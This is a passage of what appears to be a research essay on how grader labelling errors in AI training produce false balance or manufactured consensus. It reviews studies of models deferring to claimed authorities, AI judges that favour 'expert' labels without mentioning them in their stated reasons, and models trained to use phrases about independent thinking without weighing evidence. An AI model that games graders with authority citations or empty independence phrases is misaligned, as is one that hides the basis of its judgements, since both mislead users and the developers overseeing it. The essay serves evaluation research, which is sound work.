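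A model would have had little reason to distrust the WHO. Its other corrections that spring were right, for example that garlic doesn't prevent infection and that 5G phone networks don't spread the virus. A model that followed the WHO would have scored well on nearly all such questions, and the one the WHO had treated as settled too early looked just like the rest.

### Dissent over HIV

In other disputes the experts were right to reject a dissenter. In 1987 Peter Duesberg, a prominent virologist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that HIV did not cause AIDS. He later blamed recreational drugs and the medicines used to treat the disease. Researchers could test this claim by comparing people with haemophilia, some of whom had caught HIV from contaminated blood products. A British study published in 1995 found that among patients with severe haemophilia but no HIV, about 8 in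 1,000 died each year, the same as before the epidemic. Among those with HIV, the rate had reached 81 in 1,000 by the early 1990s.

Well before 2000, scientists had established that HIV causes AIDS. That year, President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa invited Peter Duesberg, who denied this, to join an official panel on AIDS. In July, more than 5,000 scientists and doctors signed the Durban Declaration, which affirmed that HIV causes the disease. A grader told to follow official bodies would have had to choose between the South African government and the WHO.

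Personal standing would not have been a better guide. Duesberg was a virologist and a member of the US National Academy of Sciences, while Morawska was a physicist who studied airborne particles. Someone who trusted only virologists would have listened to Duesberg, who was wrong. His claim had failed a direct test, whereas evidence for Morawska's was growing when she made it.

### Three ways to answer a dissenter

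A model can rebut a dissenter's argument, report that it is a minority view, or dismiss the person who makes it. For example, it could answer Peter Duesberg's claim that HIV does not cause AIDS by citing death rates among people with haemophilia, citing the number of scientists who disagree with him, or calling him a crank. All three answers reject his claim, so a grader who checks only the conclusion would give them the same score.

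| Response | Someone denying in 2000 that HIV causes AIDS | Someone arguing in April 2020 that COVID-19 is airborne |
|---|---|---|
| Rebut the argument | Right, and the most useful answer | Acceptable if the objections are sound and the question stays open |
| Report that it is a minority view | Accurate, but incomplete without the evidence | Accurate about health agencies at the time, but misleading if it implies that the question is closed |
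| Dismiss the person | An error, although the conclusion is right | An error |

The dissenter's conduct sometimes matters. If a claim depends on data that only one researcher has seen, evidence that the researcher has falsified results is a good reason to doubt it. But it is an error to dismiss a dissenter instead of answering an argument that anyone could check.

The debate over the origin of COVID-19 shows how labels can make this worse. On 19 February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". The statement did not distinguish a deliberately built weapon from a laboratory accident. In May 2021, 18 other scientists wrote in *Science* that a natural origin and a laboratory accident both remained viable. In June 2025, an expert group advising the WHO still could not settle the question.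 A grader who relied on the *Lancet* statement would have rewarded a model for treating anyone who suspected an accident as a conspiracy theorist.

Dismissing people is probably also easier to learn than rebutting them. A rebuttal requires knowledge of the subject, and a report of the balance of opinion requires knowledge of who believes what, but a dismissal such as "That claim comes from conspiracy theorists" fits almost any subject. If graders give all three responses the same score, the reward does not favour the two harder ones.

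### Asserting consensus to sceptics

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, July 2026) comes closest to measuring how models answer dissenters. Cheon asked three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution. The questions stayed the same while the user sounded neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. In 135,000 answers, Cheon counted phrases that asserted the scientific consensus, hedged, or presented two sides as equal. Cheon varied the prompts but did not train the models.

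On climate change, Llama used almost three times as much consensus language with a strongly sceptical user as with a neutral one, but its hedging and false balance barely changed. An independent AI judge compared pairs of Llama's answers and found the one written for the sceptic more assertive 63.6% of the time. Qwen's assertions increased about half as much as Llama's, and its tone softened. Mistral's answers hardly changed.

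This firmness did not extend to every subject. When a strongly sceptical user repeated a myth about vaccines, Llama asserted the consensus slightly less than it did with a neutral user. In a smaller test of five increasingly hostile messages about climate change, Llama's rebuttals of myths became firmer but its statements of basic facts became weaker. Chatbots also sometimes concede settled facts when users dispute them, so a user's scepticism can make a model either more or less firm.

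All three subjects are settled, so asserting the consensus more strongly is not an error. But counting phrases can't distinguish a rebuttal from an appeal to authority. "Scientists overwhelmingly agree" and "the pattern of warming matches greenhouse gases and not the Sun" both reject the sceptic's claim, but only the second gives a reason the user could check. Cheon's main results also leave out contested questions, where the same reaction would mean claiming a consensus that doesn't exist. It would help to know whether Llama becomes equally insistent when a user doubts that minimum-wage rises destroy jobs.

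Cheon also tested whether a simple classifier could tell from a model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. It succeeded every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral. Mistral may have stayed steady because its internal activity barely reflected the user's doubt. Under repeated pressure, it too became more assertive. These results don't identify the cause of Llama's reaction, which could be rewards for defending consensus or the many arguments with sceptics in its original training text.

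### Source labels in training

Only a few experiments show how training affects a model's use of source status, and the most relevant one is on fact-checking. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) gave models a claim and several pieces of evidence, each labelled with the reliability of its source. The models had to classify the evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it or insufficient. They also had to output a confidence level and a decision on whether to search further.

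The researchers then swapped the "high" and "low" reliability labels and left the evidence unchanged. They argue that the swap should affect a model's confidence and how readily it searches, but not its verdict on what the evidence shows. In one example, figures from the US immigration agency's website supported the claim that the agency had removed thousands of gang members. When the website's label changed from high to low, a model switched its verdict from "supported" to "not enough information".

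Swapping the labels changed 10.5% of Qwen3-8B's confident verdicts in the main test before training, and 15.0% after reinforcement learning on 311 claims. The reward covered the right verdict, the use of evidence and the format, but not reliability. The rate rose in all six combinations of dataset and prompt, but in a model half the size the changes were small and went in both directions.

One possible reason is that every training claim with a low-reliability source was false according to the answer key, so the reliability label predicted the rewarded verdict. The same thing happens when a grader infers "settled" from an official statement. But when Su and colleagues added copies of the training claims with the labels swapped, which breaks most of the link between label and verdict, the rate in the larger model barely fell, from 15.0% to 14.7%. They suggest that the training may have been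 too weak for the extra examples to have an effect.

Part of the increase may also reflect greater caution. The larger model called the evidence insufficient for 16% of claims before training and 26% afterwards, which gave it more opportunities to switch to and from that verdict. Complete reversals between "supported" and "refuted" fell from 4.2% to 2.6% of confident verdicts. The experiment shows that training can make verdicts depend more on a source's label even when that dependence isn't rewarded, but it is only weak evidence that this happens because the model learned a shortcut from the data.

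In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on a cue that did not predict the reward. They added statements such as "90% of people choose B" to exam questions and made the claimed majority right half the time. Models lost extra points for following the majority to a wrong answer. After this training, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on questions where the claimed majority was wrong rose from 70.1% to 83.3%.

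The benefit extended only weakly to claims about experts, which the training had not included. After training, accuracy on questions where a supposed authority endorsed the wrong answer rose from 73.1% to 75.6%. In the answers that the researchers read, an untrained model had often worked out the right answer before it considered the endorsement and switched. On one physics question, it correctly concluded that clocks on a fast-moving spaceship appear to run slow, then reasoned that the "authoritative analysis" must have accounted for something it had missed.

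### Authority cues in prompts

Many more experiments add a cue to the prompt without training the model. They show how existing models treat sources, but not whether labelling errors caused that behaviour. Models could have learned it from their original training text, since people usually attach words like "verified" to true statements.

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested eight models on trivia questions, adding a note that a verified source supported a particular wrong answer. In every model except Gemini-3.1-Pro, the note changed 45–88% of the answers that had been right without it. In the five open models, a tentative suggestion changed the fewest answers and a verified source the most, so the strength of the claimed authority mattered as well as the mention of an answer.

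Most of the models followed the source more readily than a user who claimed to be an expert. Kumar and Chopra looked for directions in the models' internal activity that represented endorsement by a source and endorsement by a user. In three open models, removing the source direction cut agreement with wrong sources by 64 to 78 percentage points, while removing the user direction cut it by at most 11. Training a model to stop agreeing with users might therefore leave its deference to institutions largely intact.

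Some of these answer changes could be reasonable. A model that is only 60% sure of a trivia answer should reconsider when a reliable source contradicts it. The test counts only cases where the source was wrong, so it can't show whether deferring would improve accuracy in ordinary use.

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, measured how expert endorsements can help or harm a model's accuracy. They tested 11 models on mathematics, law and medicine, and attributed right or wrong answers to people with four levels of expertise. On one set of medical exam questions, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 54.3% without help. Its accuracy rose by 38.1 points when a "board-certified physician" endorsed the right answer and fell by 35.6 points when the physician endorsed a wrong one. A wrong suggestion from a first-year student lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points.

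If the physician is right a fraction p of the time, the average change in accuracy is

38.1p − 35.6(1 − p)

This is positive whenever p is above 0.48. With a physician who is right 90% of the time, deference would add about 31 points. Relying on the physician is a good policy for a model this weak at medicine, and it lowers the test score only because half of the endorsements were deliberately wrong. More worryingly, the model also became more confident when the physician led it to a wrong answer, so a user could not have detected the error from the model's confidence.

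In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting claims about fictional people and places, so that the source was the only reason to prefer one version. The models generally favoured governments over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. Most of the models usually picked a version even when they had the option to answer that the question could not be settled.

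Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested seven models on more than 220,000 prompts and found that adding a citation, real or invented, made the models hallucinate more. The prestige of the cited venue had a negligible effect. This counts against the idea that models defer to institutions according to a simple ranking, and suggests that they sometimes respond to the appearance of support regardless of who provides it.

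An instruction can also make a model treat fringe work as authoritative. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) gave two customised versions of GPT-5.1 ten papers each from viXra, an archive that hosts many claims mainstream physicists reject. They told the models to treat these papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. When asked whether a number that describes the geometry of crystals could express the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, the ordinary model correctly answered that there was no known relationship, but a customised version answered that it could. Two physicists scored the ordinary model's answer 7 and 8 out of 10, and both gave the customised version's answer 0.

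Collins and colleagues argue that scientists learn which papers to ignore through years of contact with other specialists, whereas a model usually repeats the mainstream view because that view dominates online text. If they are right, a model that correctly dismisses fringe physics may not have weighed the evidence either. But the customised models were following an explicit order, so their answers don't show how a model would treat the same papers if it could compare them with others.

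### AI judges that favour experts

Authority cues matter more when an AI model does the grading, because its preferences then become part of the reward. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose the better of two answers and give a reason. The researchers labelled the answers with invented origins, then swapped the labels. On everyday factual questions, the judges tended to favour answers from an "expert" over those from a "human", and both over those from an AI model or an unknown source. Their written reasons almost never mentioned the labels, so a developer who read them would be unlikely to notice the preference.

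Models that reason at length before judging can also be swayed by false claims of authority. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that such models resisted these claims fairly well on matters of preference but less well on factual questions, especially when they lacked confidence in their own answer. This matters because factual questions are where a grader most needs to separate the evidence from claims of authority.

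These tests attached the status label to the answer as a whole. In training, the cue would more likely be inside the answer, in a phrase such as "according to the WHO". If judges also favour answers that cite official bodies, a policy could score higher by citing them, whether or not those bodies had good evidence. Neither study tested this by training a policy on the judges' scores.

### Anthropic's sentence on official bodies

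Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models on 22 January 2026. In the part on honesty, Anthropic asks that Claude's uncertainty reflect evidence and sound reasoning even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". It also wants Claude to disagree with experts when Claude has good reason to. A grader who applied this to the question about COVID-19 in March 2020 would have rewarded the balanced answer despite the WHO's post.

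The main objection is that the sentence encourages a model to disagree with experts when it shouldn't. A model can misread studies, and it may be most confident where it understands least. In the earlier example, a non-specialist who disagreed with the experts was wrong 86% of the time. Users who reject vaccines or believe Duesberg could also cite the sentence to urge the model to think for itself.

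The constitution's wording doesn't require a model to disagree with official positions. Expert agreement is evidence, and a calibrated model has to allow for its own mistakes, so it would normally stay close to the official position. It would depart from it when it had a specific reason, such as a study published after the position was announced. Under the constitution, a model's confidence should follow the evidence, so it should neither defer nor dissent automatically.

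The risk is greater when graders score answers against the sentence, because they may reward disagreement as a sign of independence. In one experiment, Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only on questions where the claimed majority was wrong. The model then kept its original answer in 84.2% of cases when the majority was wrong, up from 63.6%, but in only 71.2% of cases when the majority was right, down from 90.4%. It had learned to distrust the majority, which is as much a shortcut as following it.

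A model can also learn to sound independent without thinking independently. The same researchers trained another copy to imitate written examples of sound reasoning. In a sample of 50 of its answers, 89% contained phrases about thinking independently, but only 12% drew on relevant knowledge. Anthropic asks for calibration, but a grader who rewarded such phrases would encourage a model to appear calibrated without weighing the evidence.

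Even the balanced version of Wang, Zhao and colleagues' training may make a model too sceptical of consensus on real questions. In that version, the majority was right exactly half the time, so the model did best by ignoring it. Real expert consensus is right far more often, and a model that ignored it would lose good evidence. Wang, Zhao and colleagues report that their trained model did not reject genuine authorities in a separate test, but they call for tests on a wider range of reliable information before ruling out excessive scepticism.

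## Comparing the costs of the two errors

A developer who can't avoid every labelling error has to decide which kind to work hardest to prevent. That decision depends on how often each kind happens and on how much harm a balanced answer to a settled question does compared with a direct answer to a contested one.

### When to balance if the costs differ

Suppose balancing a settled question costs A, and asserting an answer to a contested one costs B, in any common unit of harm. A model puts the chance that a question is contested at q. A balanced answer does harm only if the question is settled, so its expected cost is (1 − q)A. A direct answer does harm only if the question is contested, so its expected cost is qB. Balancing is the better choice when qB is larger than (1 − q)A, which means

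q > A / (A + B)

The question about a food additive has a 40% chance of being contested. If false balance is four times as harmful as manufactured consensus (A = 4, B = 1), the threshold for a balanced answer is 0.8, so the model should answer directly. A balanced answer would have an expected harm of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, compared with 0.4 for a direct one. If manufactured consensus is four times as harmful instead (A = 1, B = 4), the threshold is 0.2 and the model should give a balanced answer, which has an expected harm of 0.6, compared with 1.6 for a direct one.

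Unequal label errors also move the threshold, but by accident. The earlier error rates of 30% and 5% lowered it to 0.31, which a developer would want only if manufactured consensus were 2.25 times as harmful as false balance.

The rule assumes that a model must choose between two forms of answer, but the model can also give the more likely conclusion, its confidence in that conclusion and the main objection. When q is near the threshold, this third form will often do less harm than either of the other two.

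### Why the rarer error can cost more

If graders label 4% of 900 settled questions as contested and 20% of 100 contested questions as settled, they produce 36 false-contested labels and 20 false-settled ones. If a false-contested label does 1 unit of harm and a false-settled label does 3, the totals are 36 and 60, so a developer who only counted mistakes would concentrate on the less harmful kind. The totals are equal when a false-settled label is 1.8 times as harmful as a false-contested one (36/20 = 1.8), and above that ratio the false-settled labels do more harm.

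These totals count each question once, but users ask some questions far more often than others. If they asked the settled questions twice as often as the contested ones, the total for the false-contested labels would double to 72 and exceed the other total.

The total harm also depends on the number of users. More than 700 million people use ChatGPT every week, according to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). If one in 10,000 of them asked the same mislabelled question in a week, 70,000 people would get much the same wrong answer. Doctors and journalists also misjudge whether questions are settled, but they don't all make the same mistake at once.

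Nobody has good figures for how often deployed models make either error, but in Cheon's tests of small open models, false balance was not the main failure.

### How false balance affects readers

Most evidence on the harm of false balance comes from experiments on news. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) showed about 400 Americans a statement on economics and a table of how a panel of leading economists had voted on it. Almost all the economists (93%) agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. They were split on whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, with 38% agreeing that it would and 36% disagreeing.

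Some participants also read one comment from an economist on each side. The comments made economists seem less united on the issues where they mostly agreed, but had little effect on the issues that divided them. On the high-agreement issues, participants who read the comments were also less inclined to think that the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. These effects appeared even though every participant saw the exact vote.

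Koehler found the same pattern with films. Participants estimated critics' overall scores from the numbers of good, mixed and bad reviews. Reading the best and worst review of each film made participants distinguish less sharply between films that critics agreed were good and films that critics disagreed about. The effect was about a third of a standard deviation in two experiments and 0.59 standard deviations in another, where participants had to rate each excerpt before moving on. Chatbot users who read an answer closely may be more like this last group.

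Later work turned to climate change, where false balance is a real worry. Imundo and David Rapp (2021) ran three experiments in which reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even alongside a mainstream view. The contrarian's expertise made no difference. A statement emphasising the wider consensus helped, according to Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*.

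Adding more experts to the correct side seems to help less than saying that the two sides aren't equal. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) reports three laboratory experiments, with 887 participants, that used a mock television debate about vaccinating against an invented disease. Watching a vaccine denier made people less willing to be vaccinated. Having five advocates for science debate one denier, instead of three against three, made no detectable difference, but a warning about false balance before the debate reduced the denier's effect. The participants were mostly students with no earlier opinion about the disease, so the warning might help less with people who already distrust vaccines.

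Changing what people think experts believe does not necessarily change what they do. *The gateway (mis)belief model* (Logemann, Rode and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed two experiments in which some Americans saw a debunked petition of over 31,000 scientists who supposedly rejected human-caused climate change. In the first, all 207 participants had learned a week earlier that 97% of climate scientists accept it. Those who then saw the petition put the figure at 83%, compared with 90% for the rest. In the second, with 755 people, the estimates were 63% for those who saw the petition and 72% for those who didn't.

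Support for action on climate change moved much less. In the first experiment, the difference was 0.17 points on a seven-point scale, which chance could explain. In the second, it was clear but small, and the petition accounted for about 2% of the variation in support, compared with 6% for perceived agreement. A single exposure therefore seems to change people's views on policy only a little. The petition was also outright false, whereas a wrongly balanced answer may contain only true sentences.

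Readers can miss a correction when a chatbot words it softly. For *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), 300 people read chatbots' replies to a student who wanted study material about a false statement, and rated the statement's accuracy before and after. Among English and German speakers, only replies that called the statement false reliably corrected readers. After those replies, 47% of English speakers' ratings and 44% of German speakers' marked the statement as inaccurate, compared with 29% in both languages after replies that only hinted at the mistake. Among Chinese speakers, only replies that combined affirmation with a hint reliably changed ratings.

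The hinting replies still favoured the truth, so an answer that gave both sides equal weight would presumably have corrected even fewer people, at least in English and German.

### How misplaced certainty affects trust

Loss of trust is one of the few harms of manufactured consensus that researchers have measured. In November 2020, before the effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccines was widely known, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 British adults to imagine a government announcement about a new vaccine (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022). One version gave the vaccine's effectiveness as 60%. The other gave a range of 50–70% and explained that the data did not allow a more precise figure. All the participants then read that the best research put its effectiveness nearer to 40%.

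The version that admitted uncertainty and the version that expressed certainty produced equal trust and equal willingness to be vaccinated at first. After the bad news, trust and willingness fell about a third of a standard deviation further among people who had heard the certain version.

The comparison has weaknesses. The certain announcement also promised that the vaccine would allow an end to restrictions, while the uncertain one expressed only a hope that it would, and people may have resented the broken promise more than the precise figure. Because the confident claim always proved wrong, the experiment couldn't measure what a government loses by sounding unsure about a claim that proves right. *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* cites evidence from other research that giving a range for a health risk can reduce understanding and the speaker's credibility.

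*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tested both mistakes in a betting game. Players saw 60 answers from a simulated AI system, each with a stated confidence. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned the truth. After ten answers with suitable confidence, some players saw five that were confidently wrong, and others saw five that were right but had low confidence. The remaining 45 answers had suitable confidence again.

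Players who had seen confident mistakes bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents for players who had seen no miscalibrated answers, and their bets recovered very slowly. Low confidence in right answers lowered bets less, but the two errors reduced later earnings by similar amounts. Players gained 4.0 cents per question after seeing confident mistakes and 4.2 cents after seeing underconfident right answers, compared with 5.2 cents for those who had seen neither.

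In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a chatbot's answer about plant care, physics or a drug dose. Most answers came with a high- or low-confidence signal. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5, learned whether the answer was right, and rated their trust again. Warren and colleagues report that confident wrong answers damaged trust more than unconfident right ones, and suggest that chatbots should lean towards caution.

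That comparison mixes confidence with correctness, though. On average, trust rose by 0.45 points when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong. High confidence added only 0.15 points to the average loss of trust. These results are a good reason for a chatbot to avoid mistakes, but a weak reason to hedge correct answers.

All three experiments also depend on people finding out the truth. If a model asserts one side of a dispute about values, such as the one over euthanasia, no later discovery can prove it wrong, and its users may never trust it less. The harm is instead that one company's model pushes millions of people towards the same side of a question they should decide for themselves.

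### Acting on an answer and undoing the harm

How much harm either error does depends on the question. False balance about whether astronauts landed on the Moon will rarely change what anyone does, but false balance about whether herbal medicine works as well as chemotherapy may lead a patient to delay treatment until the cancer has spread. Likewise, manufactured consensus matters little in a dispute over a manuscript's date, but it is serious when a patient has to choose between two treatments whose merits doctors still debate.

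People often act on what a chatbot writes. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) reports that, in clear-cut cases, community health workers in India followed 84.7% of correct answers and 58.7% of incorrect ones. When a chatbot wrote in the formal style of a health department, they followed 90.5% of correct answers and 9.1% of incorrect ones, apparently because the style made them slow down. The harm from an error therefore depends on how the answer is presented as well as on its subject.

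Some harm is easy to undo, as when a student whom a chatbot wrongly told that economists agree about the minimum wage reads a better account the next day. A chatbot can also correct itself, but *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) studied only a single error and its correction, so it's unclear whether people would keep believing a chatbot that repeatedly corrected itself. A model trained on wrong labels would repeat its mistake across conversations until the developer retrained it.

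### Can an error prevent its own correction?

People are poor at noticing a bad adviser unless they learn the right answers. Jones and colleagues had people answer questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of the questions with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the right answer after each discussion, they followed a consistently accurate assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the accurate one 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%.

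One reason to think manufactured consensus is the worse error is that nobody can yet provide the feedback that would show a firm answer to a contested question is premature. A user who doubts a balanced answer to a settled question, by contrast, can find the right answer elsewhere.

An apparent consensus may also discourage the research that would correct a mistaken view. If there is a 10% chance each month that someone publishes the evidence that overturns the view, the average wait is ten months. If the consensus deters researchers and funders and the chance falls to 2%, the average wait is 50 months, and the mistake does five times as much harm even if the harm per month stays the same. Doctors' confidence may have delayed the correct explanation of ulcers in this way.

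Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *The Table of Media Bias Elements*, describe a related effect in authoritarian states, where propaganda opens a gap between what people think and what they say in public, which makes it harder for the discontented to organise. A chatbot that always presented one view as agreed could similarly leave each doubter thinking they were alone. But Menzner and Leidner add that such apparent agreement is unstable and can collapse quickly once people see others dissent. Chatbots also have much less control over information than a state censor, and most researchers still learn about their field from colleagues and journals.

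False balance can be just as hard to correct, because the decisive evidence on a settled question already exists, and more of it won't help if every answer still presents two sides. After Andrew Wakefield suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism in 1998, many British news reports presented his claim and the medical consensus as comparable. In England, the share of two-year-olds who had received the vaccine fell from 92% in 1995–96 to 80% in 2003–04, and did not rise above 90% again until 2011–12. False balance was only one cause, but parents spent years unsure about a question that large studies had answered early in that period.

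*Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a 2026 review, finds the same fault in coverage of the US president's September 2025 warning about the painkiller and autism. That coverage presented the warning and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid.

False balance can also be exploited. A company whose product is clearly harmful has a strong incentive to fund doubt about the harm. If graders call a question contested whenever they see people arguing about it, the company can get a balanced answer by paying people to argue. The essay *A dangerous balancing act* observes that false balance usually begins as an attempt to avoid bias, which may be why graders who make this mistake believe they are being careful.

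Manufactured consensus is likely to do more harm than false balance where research is still developing, as with the spread of a new virus, because the missing evidence may arrive within months. The reverse is likely where the evidence is settled and the outcome depends on whether the public acts on it, as with childhood vaccines. A developer who uses the same values of A and B for every subject will therefore have the wrong values for one of these kinds of question.

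### The cost of a habit

The comparison so far assumes that each wrong label leads to one wrong answer. If the model also learns a habit that spreads to other topics, which of the two errors is worse can change.

In the example of 900 settled and 100 contested questions, the totals were 36 for false-contested labels and 60 for false-settled ones. If the false-contested labels teach the model to balance 10% of the 864 settled questions that graders labelled correctly, that adds about 86 wrong answers and raises the total to 122. If the false-settled labels teach it to take sides on 10% of the 80 correctly labelled contested questions, that adds eight wrong answers, each weighted 3, and raises the total to 84. False balance now has the higher total because there are more settled questions for the habit to affect. The 10% is an assumption, and the two habits might spread at different rates.

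Repeated errors also change how people read correct answers. After reading opposing reviews of ten films, Koehler's participants rated the critics' general level of agreement at 2.5, while people who had seen only the counts rated it at 3.6. Someone who regularly saw a chatbot present two sides might similarly conclude that experts rarely agree.

Manufactured consensus can also make users distrust a model on other subjects. In another round of the betting game, Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed mathematics with trivia and made the system confidently wrong about only one of them. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected subject and by 0.53 cents on the other, so more than half of the distrust carried over. Users who caught a chatbot overstating the case on minimum wages might be less willing to believe it about vaccines, where it was right.

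### Which costs are judgements

The harm values of 1, 3 and 4 in these examples are illustrative. Researchers have measured changes in perceived agreement, stated trust, intentions and small bets. Converting these measurements into A and B requires judging, for example, how many people would have to be misled about economists' views to equal the harm of one child missing a vaccine. No experiment can determine that number, and a public health agency and a civil liberties group would probably choose different ones.

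The betting game comes closest to a measured ratio. Compared with the unaffected group, players later earned 1.0 cents less per question after the underconfident answers and 1.2 cents less after the confident mistakes. Using these figures as A and B gives a threshold of 1.0/2.2, or about 0.45, which treats the two errors as nearly equal. But the figures measure only the later effects of lost trust, in a game where right and wrong bets had equal stakes. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary check by a doctor. A confident mistake on a factual question is also only partly comparable to a firm answer to a contested one, because the firm answer may turn out to be right.

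A developer doesn't need exact values to use the rule. It can be rearranged so that balancing is better when

B / A > (1 − q) / q

For the food additive, with q at 0.4, the developer only has to judge whether manufactured consensus is more than 1.5 times as harmful as false balance. To justify presenting both sides at q = 0.1, it would have to be more than nine times as harmful, and at q = 0.05, more than 19 times. Someone who wants a model to present both sides of a question that is 95% likely to be settled, just to be safe, is therefore assuming a ratio above 19.

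## Testing a trained model for these effects

A finished model contains no record of the labels used to train it, so a developer has to look for the effects of mislabelling in its answers. A high rate of hedging is weak evidence, because missing knowledge can also cause it. Comparing answers to settled and contested questions that are otherwise similar is more informative, preferably with answers from the model both before and after the suspect training.

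### Writing the questions

If every politically charged question in a test is contested, a model that gives a balanced answer to anything that sounds political will get full marks. If officials always back the stronger case, a model that repeats their position will do as well as one that weighs the evidence. The test therefore has to separately vary whether a question is settled or contested, whether it is politically charged, and what position officials take. This gives eight groups of questions.

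| | Official position fits the evidence | Official position doesn't fit the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Settled, low charge** | Do antibiotics cure colds? Health agencies say no. | Do phenylephrine tablets clear a blocked nose? In 2023 US rules still listed them as effective after an expert panel had found that they don't work. |
| **Settled, high charge** | Are humans the main cause of recent global warming? The IPCC says yes. | Do childhood vaccines cause autism? In November 2025 the US disease-control agency changed its website to say that studies had not ruled this out. |
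| **Contested, low charge** | Should healthy men in their sixties have a blood test for prostate cancer? In 2018 a US expert panel left the choice to each patient. | Would healthy adults who eat an average amount of salt live longer on less? The WHO advises all adults to stay under 5 grams a day. |
| **Contested, high charge** | Does a moderate rise in the minimum wage reduce employment? The US Congressional Budget Office gives a wide range of estimates. | Did COVID-19 start with a laboratory accident? In April 2025 the White House website presented this as fact. |

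The questions also need to be matched within a topic. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* for a simpler judgement, whether using a tool would help. They asked about a humidifier in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one, so the knowledge needed stayed the same while the right answer changed. For settled and contested questions, a pair could be "Does abortion raise the risk of breast cancer?" and "Should abortion be legal?" A model that reacts only to the topic will treat the two alike. A model that is only cautious may sometimes give balanced answers to both, but it will still do so more often for the second.

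The test should exclude topics from the suspect training data, because the model may have memorised how to answer them. The remaining topics should also differ in kind from the training data. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained an open model, OLMo 2 7B, on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of whether a person or an AI had written a German news text. The model improved at the same judgement on other newspaper articles and on textbook summaries. On chat messages, however, it began to rank human texts as more AI-like than AI texts, which a test on news alone would not have shown.

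Each question needs several wordings. When Laubrock compared six models before and after their later training, moving the question in front of the text changed the measured effect by 0.30 on average, while the effect averaged only 0.43. Some wordings should also reverse the meaning of "yes". Dong and colleagues asked both whether using a tool was wise and whether it was a mistake, and found that four of 16 models had seemed reluctant to act mainly because they tended to answer "no". To test whether a model treats a question as settled, a developer could ask both "Is this settled?" and "Is there still real debate about this?"

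### Scoring the answers

The developer can use four scores to test for the suspected effects. The first is whether the answer states one conclusion, and which one. The second is whether it presents opposing views as possibly correct, and how much space it gives them. The third is the model's confidence, which the developer can ask it to state as a number. The fourth is how the model treats dissenters. To test this, the developer can send a follow-up message arguing for a minority view and record whether the model rebuts the argument, says that few experts share the view, or dismisses the person.

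Existing scoring guides often combine opposing views and expressed uncertainty in a single score. The guide in *Jagged Judges* (2026) has an AI judge rate hedging from 1 to 5, counting opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats together. An answer that adds an opposing view could therefore get the same score as one that only expresses less confidence, and a developer would need to know which of these behaviours had changed in training.

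*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) uses a judge that scores hedging separately from stressing common ground, and an answer that simply gives in to the other person earns nothing for hedging. Separate scores would help test answers to dissenters, since a model can share a worried parent's concern for children without weakening its conclusion about vaccines.

Cautious wording is a poor substitute for a stated probability. In Sadi and colleagues' trivia test, even unhedged answers were wrong 40% of the time.

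Rating scales can also be too coarse. Suppose training raises false balance in a typical answer from 0.7 to 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. A judge limited to whole numbers may give both answers a 1. Cheon had this problem with a judge that used a 0–3 scale, and relied instead on word counts and on a judge that picked the more assertive of two answers. A judge that chooses between answers to the same question from before and after training can detect a small change, as long as it isn't told which is which and is shown them in both orders.

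The judge's own mistakes need measuring too. If it recognises 80% of balanced answers and wrongly flags 5% of direct ones, then a model that balances 10% of settled questions will appear to balance 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 12.5% of them. A developer who has checked the judge against a sample of hand-scored answers can work backwards:

true rate = (observed rate − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05)

### Separating a moved threshold from lost discrimination

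A model that presents both sides of too many settled questions may still distinguish them from contested ones but present both sides at a lower level of doubt, or it may have become worse at distinguishing them. Researchers can separate these two causes with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals.

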